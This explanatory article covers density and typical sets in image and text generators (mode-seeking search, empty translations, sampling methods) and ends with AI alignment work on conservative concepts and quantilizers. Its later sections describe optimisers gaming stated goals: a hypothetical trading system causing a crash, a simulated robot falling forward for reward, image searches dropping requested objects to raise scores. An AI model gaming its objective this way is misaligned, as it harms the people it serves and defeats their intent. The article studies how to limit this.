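Smaller changes in density can be used to control how much detail a model produces, as *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) showed. Among ordinary samples, images with higher density look smoother and those with lower density have more texture.

Their simplest method, which earlier researchers had already noticed, multiplies the starting noise by a number below 1. This raises the density of the latent vector, but it raises the density of the image only if a small step towards the latent mode changes the image in a direction that increases its log-density. This condition held for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all of those tested in a larger ImageNet model.

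The second method lets the user choose a quantile q, such as 0.99 for an image denser than 99% of samples. At each step, it multiplies the gradient of the log-density by

η = 1 + √(2D) · Φ⁻¹(q) / |σ·∇log p|²

where D is the number of dimensions, σ is the noise level, and a standard Gaussian number has probability q of falling below Φ⁻¹(q). While the image is still mostly noise, the denominator is about D. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 36,864 latent dimensions, a q of 0.99 then gives an η of about 1.017. The method therefore aims for the top 1% of densities by strengthening the gradient by less than 2%.

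The density to expect of normal images also depends on their subject. The ImageNet model's log-likelihoods for pictures of foxes and whistles had clearly different distributions, so a typical set that suits one class may not suit the other. In this model, surprise had an 84% correlation with PNG size and a 29% correlation with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension. That weakens the explanation based on dimension, or at least shows that the estimate is a poor measure of detail.

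Ordinary samples can also be flawed. Liao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Momentum Guidance* that image generators based on flow matching often produce diffuse pictures with blurry textures when used as trained. A sample can therefore be typical of an imperfect model without looking like a real photograph. To get sharper pictures, most users apply guidance, which pushes each generation step further towards what the prompt describes, but the standard form reduces variety.

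### The empty translation

With text models, it is sometimes possible to find the exact mode. Translation programs normally use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the n most probable partial ones at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation because it may discard that translation's beginning.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that cannot miss it. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program can safely abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They applied this to 2,169 sentences, using an English–German model. Quality is measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation:

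| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search gave good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that BLEU peaks at a beam size of 10 and that wider beams produce translations that are too short.

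An empty translation can be the mode and still be rare. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which a model translates a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty translation has a probability of about 1 in 2,700, so a sampler would seldom produce it. But the probability of a good translation is split among many wordings, and the best one with 12 tokens has a probability of only 1 in 15,000.

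Longer sentences have more possible wordings, and the mode was empty for almost all of Stahlberg and Byrne's sentences above 40 tokens. Three other models also produced empty modes. The rate was 25.8% of sentences for the one with the highest BLEU, and 41.2% and 47.7% for two with lower BLEU than the model in the table.

### What remains without the degenerate outputs

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters. They used LLaMA, and two versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco, that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions:

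| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | Completing stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | The same instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | The same instructions | 7.7% |

Some of the other modes were also useless. For example, LLaMA's modes often repeated the prompt. The good modes were mostly answers to factual questions that have only one correct answer.

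Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for empty translations, but Yoshida and colleagues showed that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Suppose a task has N good outputs, all equally probable, and a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of 10 bad outputs. Each bad output has probability ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/N, so a bad output is the mode if

ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a bad output is the most probable one only if more than a third of the examples are bad. For a scientific abstract that one could write in 2^100 ways, 8 bad examples in 10^30 are enough. A model that learned this second distribution exactly would almost never produce a bad output when sampled, but a search for its most probable output would always find one.

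Other kinds of noise make the mode better than the samples. Suppose someone writes good 100-word stories but misspells each word with probability 1/10. A typical story has about ten mistakes, and only one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has none, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word. The mode is therefore better for someone who wants a well-spelled story, even though it is atypical.

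If a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding the bad ones should help. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For both translations and stories, these outputs were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne had similar results on the shorter half of their test sentences. Exact search restricted to the human translation's length scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above the 37.0 for beam search, although exact search had the advantage of being given the right length.

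Fixing the length does not stop LLaMA from repeating its prompt. To avoid such answers, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first part of an answer whether the whole would be good, and added the classifier's log-probability to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the resulting answers 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5%. The classifier had learned from a model of human preferences, so it may have improved the answers in ways other than removing degenerate ones. This comparison also did not include sampling.

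The percentages of empty modes are for models from 2023 and earlier, which were much weaker than 2026 models. The argument about bad training examples doesn't depend on how good the model is.

### Repetition and the likelihood trap

In longer texts, searching for high probability often leads to repetition, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues studied with GPT-2 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The model often gives a phrase a higher probability of appearing again once it has appeared several times. Each repetition then lowers the text's probability by a smaller factor than the one before, so a loop can be more probable than any varied text of the same length. Widening the beam made the texts shorter but still left them with far fewer distinct three-word sequences than human writing.

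"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed nucleus sampling, which at each step samples from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. That set is a high-density region for the next token. Top-k sampling instead keeps the k most probable tokens.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how people's ratings of generated text change with its probability. They had GPT-2 continue news articles and other texts by 30 tokens, and asked 146 people to rate 100 continuations with a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58, about 1.9 nats of surprise per token, and then fell, which they call the likelihood trap. In their examples, a sensible continuation about a football team had a log-probability of −74, and one that repeated the prompt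 had −14.

Ratings rose with log-probability up to a turning point, then fell. For one prompt, 99.5% of samples were below that point, so ratings rose through almost the whole range in which samples occur. This supports rejecting text that is too probable, but not the idea that text of average probability is best. In a larger comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings, unmodified samples were rated worse than those from every other method except one experimental one, and lowering the temperature improved them.

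That experimental method shows why the turning point is hard to use. It rejected every text with a log-probability above −58 and favoured the most probable of the rest, yet it did worse than the standard methods. One reason is that the right cutoff varies between prompts, and for some of them −58 rejected nearly half of the samples. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) avoids a single reference value by estimating the entropy separately for each input.

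Raters' preferences also depend on more than probability. When Zhang and colleagues paired texts of equal probability, raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled from the unmodified model.

### Locally typical sampling

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues applied typicality to each word instead of the whole text. They argue that people avoid words that carry much more or much less information than expected. They found that in human text, the surprise of a word is usually close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point.

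They did not use the ordinary typical set, because unmodified samples from a language model already lie in it when the theory applies, and those samples are often incoherent. Their method instead does the following at each step:

1. Calculate the entropy H of the distribution p for the next token.
2. Rank the tokens y by |−log p(y) − H|, smallest first.
3. Keep tokens from the top of the list until their total probability reaches τ.
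4. Sample from these tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose one token has a probability of 40% and 60 others have 1% each. The entropy is 3.1 nats. The common token has a surprise of 0.9 nats and each rare token has a surprise of 4.6 nats, so the rare tokens are closer to the entropy. With τ = 0.2, locally typical sampling keeps 20 rare tokens and excludes the common one, which nucleus sampling would always keep.

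However, a text can be atypical even if each of its words is typical. For the biased coin, the surprise of heads is closer to the entropy than the surprise of tails is. With τ = 0.2, the method keeps only heads and always produces the all-heads sequence, which is the standard example of an atypical sequence.

People rated the results from 1 to 5. The standard errors are 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries:

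| Method | Stories | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Unmodified sampling | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Beam search, n = 5 | Not tested | 4.35 |

Most differences between methods are too small to mean much, and raters scored human stories no higher than GPT-2's, so the test may not have been sensitive enough. Beam search, the method closest to finding the mode, scored highest on summaries. An article restricts what its summary can say, so fewer good outputs share the probability.

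According to Yoshida and colleagues, sampling was the dominant way to generate text by 2023. The most common methods were top-k, nucleus and low-temperature sampling, which all favour probable tokens without searching for the most probable text.

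## Whether either definition can restrain a search

A search can also pursue a goal other than density, such as a bright picture or a cheap product, and use normality only to limit where it looks. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, want such a limit because a stated goal usually leaves things out. Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often set the rest to extreme values.

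### Conservative concepts

In one example from Taylor and colleagues, a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. A rule that covers only the original 10,000 screwdrivers would prevent the system from ever making a new one. Taylor and colleagues want a rule between these two, which they call a conservative concept, but they admit that it isn't yet clear what counts as a reasonable one.

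Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, explains the idea with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. The page's next example is a system that learns to make burritos from five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, nothing in the examples would make the simplest rule exclude poison. A conservative rule might exclude it anyway, because none of the five burritos contained it.

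High-density regions and typical sets are two ways to make "close to the examples" precise, and Gaussian static is a good test of both.

### A linear goal

Suppose a search maximizes one of the 3,072 values in a picture of static. The high-density region that holds 95% of samples is a ball of radius 56.6, so the highest possible value is 56.6, reached when every other value is 0. The 95% typical set covers distances from 54.0 to 56.8 from the origin, so the maximum there is 56.8, again with every other value at 0. On the shell at distance √3,072, the maximum would be 55.4.

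Both definitions therefore accept nearly the same picture, a blank grey square with one extremely bright dot. In a real sample, the largest of the 3,072 values is usually about 3.5, and the chance that a given value exceeds 56 is roughly 1 in 10^700.

Excluding the mode doesn't help because this search moves away from the mode and stops at the outer boundary. The search can go slightly further in the typical set, which has a larger outer radius. The same happens with any linear goal (a weighted sum of the values), because the best point in either set lies in the direction of the weights, about 55 standard deviations from the mode.

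If the goal is to maximize average brightness, all the weights are equal and the best point on the shell has every value equal to 1. Li and colleagues used this all-ones vector as an example of typical length with an atypical average. The vector is a blank picture, one standard deviation brighter than mid-grey.

The typical set's exclusion of points near the mode does matter when the goal favours those points. If the goal is low contrast, the high-density ball allows a mid-grey square, while a search that starts from static and stays in the typical set ends at static with 2.5% less contrast. But if the goal is a small image file, the typical set excludes the mid-grey square and still allows the all-ones picture, which compresses just as well.

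### Adding more tests

Density depends only on length here, so it does not constrain any other property of the picture. We can add tests for those properties. A test of the average value stops the search for brightness, because the average of a genuine sample rarely exceeds 0.04. The picture with one bright dot still passes, because one value of 55 among 3,072 raises the average by only 0.018.

Next we can add the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks the spread of the values. This rules out a picture in which all values but one are zero. But the search can still take ordinary static and raise a single value to 12, which hardly changes the test result and keeps the length within the limit's tolerance. The tests have cut the search's result from 56.8 to about 12, which is still far larger than any value in a sample.

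A limit on the largest value would also stop this, but not a search that tries to make the top half of the picture brighter than the bottom half. That search can take a sample of static and move all the positive values to the top. The picture still contains the same values, so it passes every test described so far, yet it is 44 standard deviations out in the direction of the goal. A test that compares neighbouring values would catch it.

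No fixed list of tests closes the gap completely. Suppose a fair coin is tossed for each of the 3,072 values, and the goal is to make the "heads" values high and the "tails" values low. The search takes a sample of static, makes every heads value positive and every tails value negative, and again reaches 44 standard deviations. Giving Gaussian values new random signs produces another Gaussian sample. Averaged over all possible coin tosses, these pictures therefore pass any list of tests fixed before the tosses exactly as often as ordinary static does. Only a test that uses the pattern of heads and tails can detect them. Requiring pictures to pass every computable test would close the gap for any pattern with a short description, but no program can run all of those tests.

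Arbital warns that strong optimisation may find dangerous instances even inside a simple, conservative concept. One remedy it suggests is to treat an instance as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the special property the search was looking for. For static, this means testing the goal's own score, which almost never exceeds 4 in a genuine sample. However, the page notes that any planned event is special in one way, because the system planned it.

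### Searching the noise of an image generator

The same problem arises in practice with image generators. Users of a diffusion model can search for the starting noise that produces the image with the highest reward, a score such as brightness or a neural network's rating of beauty. The search repeatedly changes the noise in the direction that raises the reward.

In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and searched for noise that would make the image brighter. After 50 steps, the duck was white. They think the search had moved the noise to places where samples almost never fall, and that the network makes large errors there. They give the mode, the all-zeros vector, as an example.

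Their remedy adds a penalty based on two statistics. It cuts the noise into m pieces of k numbers each, and measures how far the average piece is from zero and how far the covariance of the pieces is from that of independent Gaussian numbers. Known inequalities limit how often a genuine sample deviates that much. For example, the chance that the average piece is longer than M is at most

2 · e^(−m·M²/(2k))

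The penalty grows as these limits on the probability shrink. With 3,072 values and k = 2, the limit for the all-ones vector is about 1 in 10^333, so the penalty detects a vector that a check on length alone would miss. With k = 1, the method checks only the mean and variance of the numbers, so the vector with one value of 55 would pass, but it fails with k = 2. Tang and colleagues found that k = 1 worked less well in practice, as did k = 100, for which the inequalities are less precise.

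Tests of the penalty used goals that contradict the prompt, brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. With the penalty, the search was slightly slower, but the pictures matched their prompts much better. At the same brightness, a rabbit was more likely to stay black with the penalty than without it. When the goal was an aesthetic score, the penalty kept two other measures of quality from falling.

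A simpler and older penalty uses only the length of the noise vector. It grows as that length becomes rarer among samples, which pulls the noise towards the Gaussian shell. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, tested what such penalties miss. They started from noise in the form of a checkerboard and let each penalty alone try to turn it into something Gaussian, using the generator FLUX:

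| Penalty | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average square of the values | Strong checkerboard after 10,000 steps |
| KL | Mean and variance | Strong checkerboard after 10,000 steps |
| Kurtosis | How heavy the tails are | Strong checkerboard after 10,000 steps |
| Tang and colleagues | Mean and covariance of pieces | Some visible structure, unnatural textures |
| Hwang and colleagues | Mean, average square and power spectrum | Looks like noise, gives a clean picture |

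The first three were bound to fail on an exact checkerboard. They depend only on which values occur, so they change equal values by the same amount, and the checkerboard keeps its two levels.

Hwang and colleagues compare averages of the power spectrum over random groups of 16 frequencies, which leaves room for natural variation. They explain that pushing each frequency towards its most likely strength would produce a spectrum unlike any sample, because white noise has some strong frequencies and some weak ones. A penalty against atypical noise can therefore itself push the search towards a mode.

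In a search for a higher aesthetic score, their penalty gave better results than the others at every stage. Without a penalty, two quality measures that the search did not use got steadily worse, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. But they caution that a low penalty doesn't guarantee Gaussian noise. Both their penalty and Tang and colleagues' ignore the original order of the values, because they shuffle them at random before testing. On average, the smooth gradient made by sorting a sample therefore gets exactly the same penalty as the sample itself.

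### Normal noise and abnormal pictures

Even a perfect test of the noise might not restrain a search. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIRA* that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture, so keeping the noise close to where it started doesn't keep the picture close to the original. When they ran Tang and colleagues' method, with its penalty, to make pictures darker, it produced almost completely black ones that left out the white cat in the prompt. When they used it to raise an aesthetic score, it produced a high-scoring picture without the fly the prompt asked for.

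MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from what the original noise would give. On a measure of distance from 900 ordinary pictures, it scored 0.063 and the earlier method scored 0.281. In a study, 100 participants preferred its pictures in 80% of comparisons, but in only 56% with SDXL, a larger model. MIRA gets lower rewards, as one would expect if part of the reward came from abnormal pictures. Its estimate is also a single number, the total squared slope of the log-density on the way from noise to picture, and the formula penalises only a fall in that number.

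Another common approach retrains the generator to earn more reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty mainly slowed the growth of the reward. Runs with and without it showed similar faults once they had reached similar rewards. When the only reward was GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, the model often simplified the composition and left out the background. The paper's remedy was to train for several rewards at once.

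### Sampling instead of maximising

Both definitions describe a set that holds most of the probability, and a search then picks one point from that set. This restricts the search only weakly, because a set with 95% of the probability also contains countless points that no sample will ever come near. Jessica Taylor proposed a different restriction in a paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of the paper (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which may disregard whether it causes a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

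Taylor's quantilizer needs a base distribution of acceptable outcomes and a fraction q. It ranks the outcomes by how well they meet the goal and draws one at random from the best fraction q. For q = 1%, one can approximate this by drawing many samples from the base distribution, keeping the best 1%, and choosing one of those at random.

When the search is for static with one high value, setting q = 1% makes that value exceed 2.33, with an average of 2.7, and leaves the others as ordinary static. The high value is much less extreme than 56.8, and the result passes nearly any test that static passes.

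If outcome a has probability D(a) under the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q, so no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For example, if one burrito in a million is poisonous under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses a poisonous one with probability at most one in 10,000, even if poison improves the score.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under a worst-case assumption, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. Suppose we know only that some harm the goal doesn't mention averages at most k under the base distribution D. In the worst case, all of the harm falls on the outcome a whose probability a strategy S raises by the largest factor. The harm there can be k/D(a), so the expected harm under S is k · S(a)/D(a). To keep this to at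 most k/q for every such harm, S(a) can't exceed D(a)/q for any outcome a. The strategy with the highest average score within that limit gives each outcome the most probability allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from the exchange argument used for high-density regions, with the goal's score in place of density.

It also explains why a penalty gives no such guarantee. Carey notes that when outcomes form a continuum, each one has base probability zero. A method that picks the one outcome with the best mix of reward and normality therefore raises that outcome's probability by an infinite factor, and nothing limits the harm it can do.

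### The price of a quantilizer

Small improvements in the goal are expensive:

| Fraction q | Average of the chosen value | Most that a rare fault can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.7 | 100 times |
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | 1 million times |

The last row also needs at least a million samples for each choice. Image generation shows the same trade-off. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary pictures had an aesthetic score of 5.4. Generating pictures for ten minutes and keeping the best raised the score to 6.5, while searching the noise for three minutes raised it to 7.2. The gap is sometimes smaller. With equal computing time, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred MIRA's pictures to the best of 50 samples in 53% of comparisons when the goal was a high aesthetic score, but in 80% when the goal was a dark picture, which ordinary sampling seldom produces.

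The guarantee also applies only when the goal can leave out harms but not benefits. If it can also leave out large benefits, those benefits may offset serious harms in the base distribution's average, and selection can then keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that in this case only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated goal differs from the real one. In one task, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the aim was to move forward, and a system that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better at the real goal than the maximisers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, driving a car up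 a hill and playing pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball, which had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was fewer than four games.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a system makes ten independent choices with q = 1%, an event that depends on all ten can become up to 10^20 times as likely.

Taylor and colleagues call the choice of base distribution the main problem, because a random draw from it has to be safe and a random draw from its top 1% has to solve the task. If the base distribution comes from a trained model, a quantilizer tolerates errors that ruin a density threshold. In the earlier example with a million images, a model that gave 1% of its probability to anomalies ranked them all above the normal images. A quantilizer that draws from the best 10% of this model's samples (q = 10%) produces an anomaly at most 10% of the time. With q = 1% the limit rises to 100%,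 and the quantilizer may produce only anomalies if the goal favours them.
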